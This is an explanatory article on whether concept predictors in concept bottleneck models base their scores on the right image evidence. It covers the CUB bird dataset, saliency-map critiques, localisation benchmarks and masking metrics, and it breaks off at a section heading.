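# Whether concept predictors in bottleneck models detect concepts from the right evidence

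## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what counts as the right evidence for a concept?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes predictions in two steps. It first scores an input, usually an image, on a list of concepts that people have named in advance, such as "grey tail" or "hooked bill". It then uses those scores to predict a label, such as the species of the bird. The design appeals to people who want to check a model's work, because they can correct a wrong score, such as a high "grey tail" score for a bird with a brown tail, and get a new prediction. This assumes that the "grey tail" score is based on the tail. Several groups of researchers have found cases where a concept's score is not based on the feature it names, and how serious the problem is depends largely on what counts as the right evidence for a concept.

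### Two stages and three ways to train them

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor $g$ maps the input $x$ to $k$ numbers, called concept scores, and a label predictor $f$ maps those scores to a label. The model's output is therefore $f(g(x))$. The design is called a bottleneck because the input can affect the label only through the $k$ scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave it its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They revived an idea that face and animal recognition systems had used around 2009, before end-to-end networks became more accurate.

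Training requires images that come with both a label and the true value of every concept. Independent training fits $g$ to the true concepts and separately fits $f$ to predict labels from the true concepts, so that the two halves first meet at test time. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way and then fits $f$ on the scores that $g$ outputs. Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss:

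$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

When $\lambda$ is near zero, the concept labels have almost no effect on joint training, which then produces an ordinary classifier. As $\lambda$ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Joint training is the only regime in which the label loss updates the concept predictor, so only joint training can change a concept score to improve label prediction. Koh and colleagues' joint model misclassified the species in 19.9% of bird photographs, compared with about 24% for the other two regimes and 17.5% for a network trained without concepts. All three CBMs got roughly 3% of the concept values wrong.

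An intervention replaces a concept's score with a corrected value and recomputes the label. Koh and colleagues also trained CBMs on knee x-rays, where the label is an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 and the ten concepts are radiologists' findings such as bone spurs. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the model's error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

### The bird dataset and its two kinds of label

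Much of the evidence about concept scores comes from a single dataset, CUB. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr. Crowd workers marked the position and visibility of 15 body parts in each photograph, and the published position is the median over five workers. These part annotations (keypoints) are points, not outlines, so they don't show exactly which pixels belong to the tail, for example. Workers also answered 28 questions about each bird's colours, patterns and shape, and the answers were converted into 312 yes-or-no attributes. Each image's attributes came from only one worker, who was not a birding expert and who also rated their certainty from 1 ("not visible") to 4 ("definitely").

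Koh and colleagues found these answers too noisy to use directly. One worker would call a species' belly red and another rufous. They took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept only the attributes that the vote had assigned to at least 10 species, which left 112. The voted labels are called class-level labels because they are identical for every photograph of a species. The original answers, one set per photograph, are instance-level labels. The knee x-rays have instance-level labels throughout.

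In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of label agree on about 82% of all image-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers rated "definitely" raised the figure to about 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker recorded a concept that is marked absent in the species label. This happens, for example, when females or young birds differ from the majority of their species. In the remaining conflicts, the concept is marked present in the species label but the worker did not record it, often because the part was hidden.

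"Grey tail" combines two CUB attributes, one for the upper side of the tail and one for the under side. Both are in the reduced set of 112, according to the attribute list in *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, from the PyTorch Concepts library for concept-based models. For most purposes, one can treat them as a single concept.

### Local region, locality and grounding

Picture a bird in profile on a branch, with its head on the left, a grey tail on the right and leaves behind it. To decide whether the tail is grey, a person needs to see the tail and, to a first approximation, nothing else. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, turn this thought into a definition. The local region of concept $j$ in image $x$, written $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$, is a minimal set of input features (here, pixels) that suffices to predict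 the concept fully. A concept score has locality if it depends on nothing outside that region:

$$g_j(x') = g_j(x) \quad \text{whenever } x' \text{ and } x \text{ agree on } \mathcal{L}_j(x)$$

Repaint the leaves, or give the bird another species' head, and the score for "grey tail" should stay where it was. (Raman and colleagues use "locality" for the property of the data and speak of models "respecting" it, but the requirement on the model is the same.)

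Locality only requires that a predictor not depend on parts of the image outside the concept's region. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every image meets this requirement but is useless. So does a predictor that identifies barred tails by their grey colour because the barred tails in its training photographs happened to be grey. It uses only the tail, but it would be wrong about a barred brown one.

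Saralajew and colleagues further require a grounded score to be driven by the evidence that a human would inspect to judge the concept. For example, turning a bird's grey tail brown lowers a grounded "grey tail" score. Saralajew and colleagues also use "local" for features that a network computes from one small patch of the image. This is a different property, because the patch might be on the bird's head rather than its tail.

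### Bypass, leakage and wrong evidence

A model can give "grey tail" a high score and name the species correctly even if it did not find a grey tail or did not use that finding in its prediction. This can happen for three reasons.

The label predictor may bypass the concept scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes a model that allows this as $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\hat{c}$ denotes the concept representations and $\psi(x)$ is an unconstrained summary of the image that reaches the label predictor separately. The "grey tail" score could then be exactly 0 or 1, computed from the tail feathers and always correct, while $f$ predicts the species from $\psi(x)$ alone. Designers add these side channels deliberately when the concept list is too short to determine the label.

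Something close to the pure case turns up in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which compared several architectures on how much surplus information their concept scores carry about the label. A variant called ECBM came out at 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary CBM. That looks excellent until one learns the reason, which is that ECBM predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. (The comparison rests on one training run per architecture.)

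Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept by a vector as well as a score and pass the vectors to the label predictor, which lets it partly bypass the scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained a CEM on class-level labels, and it named the species correctly in 76.9% of test images. A linear classifier was correct in 69.7% when given only the CEM's scores, and the same kind of classifier was correct in 75.0% when given the vectors. The lower accuracy with scores is therefore probably due to information the scores lack, not to a weak classifier.

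In concept leakage the label predictor does use the scores, but the scores carry more than their names express. Espinosa Zarlenga states this with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the amount that knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A score $\hat{C}_i$ leaks information about the label $Y$ if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the concept's true value. It leaks information about another concept if the same inequality holds with $C_j$ in place of $Y$. Now let the "grey tail" score depend on the colour of the tail and on nothing else, but let it come out at 0.8 for pale grey and 0.95 for slate. Both values mean "present". A label predictor can still use the difference to separate pale-tailed species from slate-tailed ones, although the concept as named makes no such distinction. Here the evidence is right, there is no side channel, and the score leaks.

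In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained CBMs on the knee x-rays with one concept in the bottleneck and compared each with a predictor that received the concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the predictor given the true value was off by 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, while the jointly trained CBM was off by 0.44 to 0.50. A single finding about one part of the knee cannot explain the lower error, so the CBM's concept score must have carried other information about the grade. CBMs trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to those of the predictor given the true value.

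Experiments in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) suggest that some leakage may be hard to avoid whenever scores are continuous. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a controlled amount of leakage is useful when the concept list is incomplete.

A concept score can still be computed from the wrong evidence when there is no bypass and no leakage. Suppose the concept predictor recognises the species from the bird's head, then outputs exactly 1 if the class-level list gives that species a grey tail and exactly 0 if it does not. The label predictor uses only the scores, so there is no bypass. If the species recognition is reliable, the score equals the class-level label and carries exactly as much information about the species, so by the inequality above it does not leak. But the predictor never uses the tail. Whether the score counts as leaky can depend on the labels it is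 compared with. Instance-level labels vary within a species and usually carry less information about it, so the same score would probably count as leaky against them, although it is computed from the wrong evidence under either kind of label.

Saralajew and colleagues argue, but do not test, that using the wrong evidence for a concept is especially harmful to interventions. If the "grey tail" score has been tracking the head, a label predictor $f$ trained on that score has learned to predict the species from information about the head. When a birder inspects the tail and corrects the score, $f$ uses her information about the tail as if it were about the head.

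Papers use these terms differently. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as one route for leakage, whereas Raman and colleagues argue that leakage and locality are separate. Distinguishing side channels, leakage and locality is useful because they have different remedies. Removing the side channel doesn't fix a score that comes from the head, and neither does rounding the scores to 0 and 1.

### Where the definitions strain

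The relevant region is easy to identify for the tail of a bird in profile, but harder for "large bird". No single part of the bird determines its size, so Raman and colleagues treat the entire input as the local region for global concepts like this one. They exclude these concepts from their study because every predictor has locality when there is nothing outside the region to depend on.

Grounding is still a meaningful test for "large", but the right evidence is less clear. CUB defines "large" as 16 to 32 inches, and a photograph doesn't show absolute size. A person judges it from the bird's proportions, from the twig it is sitting on, or by recognising the species and remembering how big it is. For this concept, background and species cues are arguably what a competent observer uses. The difficulty affects few CUB concepts. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized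 Attention* (2026) counts 293 of the 312 attributes as specific to a part. The other 19 match the number of size and body-shape attributes on the list, and only five of those, not including "large", are among the 112.

If we then crop the photograph so that the tail is out of frame, no pixels show whether the tail is grey, and the local region does not exist. The bird presumably still has a tail, and CBM work handles the label in several incompatible ways. The class-level label for a grey-tailed species is still 1. When Koh and colleagues simulated interventions, they set the corrected value of any concept not visible in the image to 0, which treats a concept that can't be seen as absent. The loader from PyTorch Concepts has an optional mode that chooses the label by a fair coin flip when the worker marked the attribute as not visible. Saralajew and colleagues, when training on instance-level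 labels, keep the worker's answer but give it a tenth of the normal weight. A model trained to predict a confident 1 on such images has to use evidence other than the tail. Whether that is a fault or a reasonable inference depends on whether "grey tail" means that the image shows one or that the bird has one.

A concept with several sufficient cues causes a subtler problem. Any reasonably large patch of tail feathers shows that the tail is grey, so many minimal sets of pixels fit the definition. If a predictor uses the left half of the tail and an experimenter hides the right half, the score will not change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the predictor ignores the tail. In practice, people avoid this by treating the entire part as the region, which is sensible but requires a person to decide where the tail begins and ends.

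The phrase "suffices to predict" has a more serious problem. If grey tails and grey backs always occur together in a dataset, the back suffices to predict the tail there, so the definition, read literally, counts the back as a local region for "grey tail". *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) identifies concepts that always occur together as one of the conditions under which predictors come to rely on irrelevant features. The definition works only if "suffices" means that the region's pixels determine whether the tail is grey for any bird, not merely that they correlate with the answer in the training photographs.

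What counts as the right evidence depends partly on the image and partly on the user. Where the tail is, whether it is visible, and whether repainting the leaves would change its colour are facts about the image that don't depend on anyone's expectations, give or take some annotation error. But someone has to decide whether the underside of the tail counts and where grey becomes buff. Even the assumption that only the tail matters fails at sunset, when a careful observer looks at the rest of the scene to correct for the orange light. Saralajew and colleagues openly accept this dependence on the user and ask whether the evidence behind a score matches what a user expects the concept to rest on. Users might disagree about the evidence for "large bird", but they would mostly agree about "grey tail", and a "grey tail" score that comes from the head is wrong on any reading.

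### Why concept accuracy cannot settle the question

Koh and colleagues proposed measuring concept accuracy on held-out images to check that predicted concepts match the true ones. Their error of about 3% is weaker evidence than it seems, because on average only about one concept label in ten is positive, and a model that answered "absent" to everything would be right about 90% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't rule out leakage, which *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes as a problem even for accurate concepts.

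Concept accuracy compares a model's outputs with labels, so it doesn't measure how the model arrived at those outputs. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can score well if the validation set is skewed. Class-level labels on CUB create this skew because every photograph of a species gets the labels that fit the majority of that species. A predictor that identifies the species from the head and looks up the tail colour can therefore reach 100% concept accuracy. A predictor that reports what each photograph shows would score lower, because it would be marked wrong for every hidden tail and every bird that differs from the majority of its species.

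## What do saliency maps and part annotations show about where concept scores come from?

The first researchers to check where concept scores come from used saliency maps. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its estimated contribution to a network's output. Researchers usually draw one for a label such as "crow", but the same methods work for a concept score such as "grey tail", which is also an output. On CUB, the maps rarely single out the part that a concept names. This may reflect faults in the CBMs or in the maps, because some saliency methods produce similar pictures whatever the network has learned.

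### From a concept score back to the pixels

The simplest saliency map is the gradient $\partial g_j(x)/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the score for concept $j$ would change if pixel $i$ changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every pixel. These maps tend to be speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image.

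Gradients can miss evidence that a network uses. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because of $x$. Similarly, if a tail is so plainly grey that the concept score has levelled off, the tail could vanish from a gradient map.

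Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any evidence, often a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. The pixels' attributions add up to $g_j(x) - g_j(x')$, so if "grey tail" scores 0.95 on the photograph and 0.05 on the baseline, the map divides 0.90 among the pixels. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that the factor in front of the integral gives more weight to pixels that differ strongly from the baseline. A pixel that equals the baseline gets zero however the network uses it, so the map can't show a perfectly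 black feather as evidence for "black wings" if the baseline is black.

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the concept score as a quantity to share out. The output neuron passes its score down to the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and those neurons do the same until the shares reach the pixels. If neuron $b$ has activation $h_b$ and feeds neuron $a$ in the next layer with weight $w_{ab}$, the basic rule for its relevance $R_b$ is

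$$R_b = \sum_a \frac{w_{ab} h_b}{\sum_{b'} w_{ab'} h_{b'}} R_a$$

A neuron that supplied three quarters of another neuron's input receives three quarters of that neuron's relevance. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. One of several variants counts only positive contributions.

### The early maps of CUB concepts

Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for jointly and independently trained CBMs on CUB. For "wing pattern" they averaged the integrated-gradients maps for three values (solid, spotted and striped). In both models the averaged map covered the entire bird, not just the wing. For "leg color" they compared gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and none of the three highlighted the leg.

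All these maps came from training images on which both models had predicted the concepts correctly, so mistaken predictions can't explain them. Joint training can't explain them either, because the two models' maps looked much alike even though the label loss never updates the concept predictor in an independent CBM.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to CBMs from all three training regimes. The concept predictors got 95% to 97% of CUB's class-level labels right. Relevance again spread over most of the bird, and different concepts often had nearly the same map. For a photograph of a Bewick's wren, one model scored "brown crown" at 0.997 and "pointed wings" at 0.998, and the two maps were hard to tell apart. The bird's eye was highlighted in many maps,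 sometimes with strong positive relevance and sometimes with strong negative. For some pairs of concepts, one scored as present and the other as absent, the two maps had the same shape but opposite signs.

Occasionally a map looked right, as when one model's map for the dagger-shaped bill of an elegant tern highlighted the bill. But the maps for other concepts in the same photograph highlighted the same features, so anyone who saw only the bill map would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The models also gave a correct high score to "bill shorter than head" for a sparrow whose bill was not visible.

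Furby and colleagues suspected that the class-level labels, which describe male and female mallards identically, were at fault. The same group later followed this up with experiments on playing cards and x-rays.

### How far to trust the maps

Furby and colleagues published concept maps for only four birds, and Margeloiu and colleagues for only a few, apparently chosen by hand. Margeloiu and colleagues also questioned their own method, suggesting that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

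Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already given reasons to doubt some saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map which explains a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. In another they trained a network on shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, changed a great deal in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector.

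The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a junco after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although its pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost as soon as randomisation began. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the remaining outline to the method's multiplication of the gradient by the input. When the gradient is random, the structure of the image dominates the product.

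This weakens the evidence from the "wing pattern" maps, because integrated gradients would also highlight roughly the entire bird for a network that had learned nothing. The "leg color" result is stronger because gradients and SmoothGrad, which do respond to what a network has learned, also missed the leg. It still isn't conclusive, since gradients can miss a leg that has already raised the score to its maximum.

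The maps of Furby and colleagues have a different weakness. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studies the variant of relevance propagation that counts only positive contributions. In this variant, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Over many layers, the product of these matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. At that point, the choice of output can change only the map's overall scale or sign. On VGG-16, a standard image network, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical.

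Furby and colleagues also used VGG-16, and they applied the positive-only rule in the seven convolutional layers nearest the image. One would therefore expect their method to produce shared maps and reversed signs even if the concepts had used different evidence. The other rules they applied in the upper layers may have weakened this effect, although Sixt and colleagues report that considerable convergence remains with a mixture of rules on another network, ResNet-50. So the shared maps are, on their own, weak evidence that different concepts rely on the same pixels.

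Later work only partly supports the critics. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the results of the randomisation tests depend on the task and the images. In its experiments on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, the maps highlighted the right object, and even guided backpropagation passed the tests. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews a similar dispute. In one benchmark, which removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the network, several methods performed about as well as random rankings, but later researchers showed that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort such results. Others changed saliency maps by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice.

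A method that needs no backward pass provides some support for the early findings. Saralajew and colleagues located the image patches that most strongly activated each of a few concepts. With class-level labels, these patches were often on the head, even for concepts unrelated to it, which fits the repeated highlighting of the eye in the earlier maps. These are also selected examples, but the method doesn't share the weaknesses of relevance propagation.

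### Scoring the maps against annotated parts

CUB's part annotations let researchers measure how accurately saliency maps locate a part, rather than judge it by eye. Using their independent model, Furby and colleagues measured the distance from the most salient pixel to the annotated point for the relevant part. With relevance propagation, the distance averaged around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. It was about the same with plain gradients and about a third larger with integrated gradients. Two random points in a square of that size would be about 156 pixels apart on average, so the maps did better than chance, but not by much.

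Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a benchmark. They start with one case in which a CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%. The map for this concept concentrated on the bird's underside, and removing the head from the picture lowered the probability only to 82.7%.

Their benchmark crops each photograph to the bird and resizes it, so that all birds are about equally large, and keeps only concepts that belong to a body part. For existing CBMs it then builds a localisation map for each concept with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM works on the network's last set of feature maps $A^k$, which are coarse grids that record how strongly feature $k$ responds at each position. It averages the gradient of the concept score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$ and computes

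$$\text{map} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM++ chooses the weights differently. Huang and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image, find its highest point, and centre a box of 90 by 90 pixels on it. The concept passes on that image if the annotated region lies inside the box. Since CUB marks parts as points, this amounts to asking whether the point for the forehead, say, falls in the box. If $q_c$ is the share of the images with concept $c$ on which that concept passes, the concept trustworthiness score is the plain average of these pass rates over all $C$ concepts:

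$$S = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_C}{C}$$

They scored four existing designs on eight backbones, the pretrained networks that supply the image features. The standard CBM is Koh and colleagues' design. A hard CBM passes only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor. A label-free CBM gets its concepts from a language model and a vision–language model instead of human annotators, and a post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to an already trained network. The table gives the scores in per cent.

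| Backbone | Standard CBM | Hard CBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.6 | 26.4 | 29.5 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 32.3 | 36.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.9 | 20.6 | 28.1 | 40.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 28.9 | 40.5 |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 16.2 |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

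No existing design reached a trustworthiness score of 50% on any backbone, and the standard CBM never exceeded 26.2%. Better species recognition did not go with better localisation. The standard CBM identified species most accurately on Swin-S, at 81.5%, but its trustworthiness score was also lowest there. The hard CBM scored close to the standard CBM, so restricting the bottleneck to yes-or-no values did little to move the peaks.

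The last three backbones are vision transformers, and their low scores are harder to interpret. If the images are 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, the box covers about 16% of the picture. A peak placed at random would then pass at most 16% of the time, and nearly all the transformer scores are at or below that level. The concept predictors may be using the wrong parts of the bird, but uninformative maps would produce the same scores, and Grad-CAM++ was designed for convolutional networks. When Sundararajan and colleagues looked for ways to evaluate saliency methods, they found no empirical test that could distinguish errors in the model from errors in the map.

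The benchmark table also has no row for a map that doesn't depend on the model. *READ* (2026), a paper on saliency maps for video, shows why such a control would be useful. Its control always highlights the centre of the frame, yet it locates hands and objects fairly well because people tend to film things in the middle of the picture. Cropping each photograph around the bird puts the subject in the centre even more reliably.

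### The suspicion about average pooling

Huang and colleagues suspect that the fault lies in average pooling, a step that most image networks take just before their final layer. The network averages each feature over all positions and passes on only the averages. If the concept predictor is a single linear layer with weights $w_{jk}$ and there are $Z$ positions $p$, the score for concept $j$ before any final squashing, and apart from a constant, is

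$$s_j = \sum_k w_{jk} \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p A^k_p = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p \sum_k w_{jk} A^k_p$$

The layer applies the same weights at every position, so it doesn't tie a concept to a particular place in the image. A feature that responds to a crow's head can therefore raise the "black wings" score as effectively as one that responds to black wing feathers.

This explains how a model can use the wrong evidence, but not why training would lead it to. Pooling also can't be the only cause of the low scores. According to Huang and colleagues, the earlier designs all use it, yet those designs' scores on ResNet-152 range from 18.9% to 40.1%. Huang and colleagues also built a CBM without pooling, which mostly scored higher, but they took its maps from the model's own internal scores instead of Grad-CAM++, so the comparison changes both the pooling and the mapping method.

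### Why a well-placed peak is not enough

Even if the peak for "grey tail" falls on the tail, the tail might account for only a third of the score and the head for a quarter, because the test ignores the rest of the map. The test also can't distinguish a predictor that responds to the tail's colour from one that responds to its shape.

The position of the peak is an uncertain guide to where the evidence comes from. Each cell in the last feature map has a receptive field, the area of the image that can influence it, and in a deep network this can be much larger than the patch under the cell. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a cell may not represent the part of the image at the same position. A peak over the tail might therefore carry information from the head.

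A simpler problem is that the parts of a bird's head are close together. Of the 112 concepts, 24 describe the bill, eye, forehead, crown or head pattern. If the box covers the whole head, a predictor that used the eye for every concept would pass on all 24 and fail on most of the others. It would score a little over 20%, which is about what the standard CBM scores on convolutional networks. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a score averaged over all parts can't rule out that the CBM also relies on the eye. Separate scores for each part would help, because a high pass rate for tails is much less likely to be accidental.

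The results also depend on the choice of map method. Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ because it performed best in their comparison of methods, but a map that matches the annotations better does not necessarily show more accurately what the network used. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on photographs of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper and fitted the fingers closely, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the hand and beyond. But when the network received only the region that Grad-CAM++ had highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average, so it had been using evidence outside that region. The same comparison on CUB concepts might give a different result.

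Training can also improve a map's localisation without changing what the model relies on. *SketchXplain* (2026), a system that explains image classifiers with sketches, draws one Grad-CAM map per concept and penalises highlighted pixels that are far from the concept's location, so good localisation is partly a product of the penalty. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured localisation and faithfulness to the model separately on brain scans with outlined tumours. They trained a classifier to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of maps that peaked inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. To test faithfulness, they removed or restored image regions in the order that the maps ranked them and recorded how the prediction changed. One measure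 improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

Their study used one dataset and one random seed, and its classifiers predict tumour types, not concepts. But in CBMs too, a peak test measures only whether a saliency map agrees with an annotation. Finding out whether the "grey tail" score depends on the tail requires changing the tail in the image.

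## What happens to a concept score when parts of the image are hidden or altered?

If someone hides a bird's tail and the "grey tail" score stays at 0.95, seeing the tail was not necessary for that score. Repainting the leaves behind the bird might instead lower the score to 0.1, which would show that the leaves affect it, regardless of where a saliency map peaks. Raman and colleagues built three metrics on this idea, and Saralajew and colleagues later ran a similar test with an extra control. For most of the models they tried on CUB, hiding the part that a concept names changed its score little more than hiding another part did. However, the metrics sometimes rank models differently, and a score that barely changes has more than one possible explanation.

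### Three metrics

Locality leakage is the largest change in a concept score that someone can cause by altering only the pixels outside the concept's local region. For an image $x$ and $k$ concepts, Raman and colleagues average this change over the concepts:

$$\text{leakage}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \; \max_{x' \,=\, x \text{ on } \mathcal{L}_j(x)} \big| g_j(x') - g_j(x) \big|$$

The search for the altered image $x'$ uses projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that changes the score most while leaving the local region as it was. Suppose "grey tail" scores 0.9 and "hooked bill" scores 0.1. With the tail held fixed, the search lowers "grey tail" to 0.2. With the bill held fixed, it raises "hooked bill" to 0.4. The changes are 0.7 and 0.3, so the leakage is their average, 0.5. The search resembles an adversarial attack, except that it can only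 change pixels outside the region and the changes don't have to be too small to notice.

Locality intervention compares existing images instead of constructing new ones. For image $i$ and concept $j$, it takes all images in which the concept has the same true value and finds the one whose score differs most:

$$\max_{l \,:\, c_j^{(l)} = c_j^{(i)}} \big| g_j(x^{(l)}) - g_j(x^{(i)}) \big|$$

If three photographs of grey-tailed birds score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 for "grey tail", the value for the first photograph is 0.95 minus 0.60, or 0.35. The reasoning is that the other concepts vary between photographs, so if the score changes while the tail stays grey, it must be responding to one of them.

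That doesn't follow, because the metric holds the concept's label constant but lets its region change. The third bird might have a paler tail with a twig across it, and a predictor that used only the tail could reasonably give it 0.60. The metric can also fail to detect a predictor that uses the wrong evidence. If every score is within $e$ of the true value, the scores for two images with the same true value can't differ by more than $2e$, so any accurate and confident predictor gets a low result. A predictor that recognises the species from the head and looks up its tail colour in the class-level list would get exactly 0. On photographs, locality intervention is therefore closer to a measure of worst-case accuracy than of locality. Raman and colleagues used it mainly to show that scores become steadier when the training data contain more combinations of concepts.

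For masking, they hide one region at a time. Let $m(x, j)$ be the image with the local region of concept $j$ filled with a fixed value, such as black, and let $S_j$ be the set of concepts that have a different region from $j$. Then, for one image,

$$\text{relevant} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j} \big| g_j(m(x, j)) - g_j(x) \big|$$

$$\text{irrelevant} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j} \frac{1}{|S_j|} \sum_{j' \in S_j} \big| g_j(m(x, j')) - g_j(x) \big|$$

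Suppose the score for "grey tail" starts at 0.90. Hiding the tail lowers it to 0.60, hiding the bill lowers it to 0.85, and hiding the wing lowers it to 0.75. This concept adds the tail drop, 0.30, to the relevant sum and the average of the other two drops, 0.10, to the irrelevant sum. A predictor that has locality and uses the concept's region should have a high relevant value and an irrelevant value near zero. The masking contrast is the difference between the two values, here 0.20.

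### Shapes, birds and everyday objects

Raman and colleagues created a synthetic dataset in which information from the wrong part of the image doesn't help a predictor detect a concept. Each image has one, two, four or eight fixed locations, and each location holds either a triangle or a square. Every location has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle", and the label is whether the image contains at least one square. The shapes are independent, so a square on the left gives no information about the shape on the right. The training sets have 256 images for one or two objects and 1,024 for four or eight.

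For CUB, they used the usual 112 concepts. CUB marks body parts as points, so they hid each part by blacking out pixels in a disc around its point. The disc's radius was 0.3 times the image width, so it could cover up to 28% of a square picture. To avoid covering neighbouring parts, they blacked out only the pixels closer to this point than to any other part's point.

COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with boxes drawn around the objects. Raman and colleagues picked ten kinds of object at random and treated the presence of each as a concept. The label indicates whether the photograph contains any object from a fixed subset of the ten. They used the boxes as masks.

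The experiments covered four kinds of model: an ordinary CBM, a CEM, a label-free CBM and a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors to express uncertainty. Each experiment used three random seeds. The contrast in the last column is the relevant value minus the irrelevant one.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Leakage | Relevant | Irrelevant | Contrast |
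|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM | 100.0% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 | 0.448 |
| Shapes | CEM | 100.0% | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.025 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 100.0% | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.055 |
| CUB | CBM | 67.1% | – | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 74.6% | – | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| CUB | CEM | 68.1% | – | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 68.2% | – | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
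| COCO | CBM | 83.9% | – | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| COCO | CEM | 83.6% | – | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 83.3% | – | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

The leakage column is empty for the photographs because an unrestricted search can distort a photograph until it no longer resembles anything in the dataset.

### Masks on photographs

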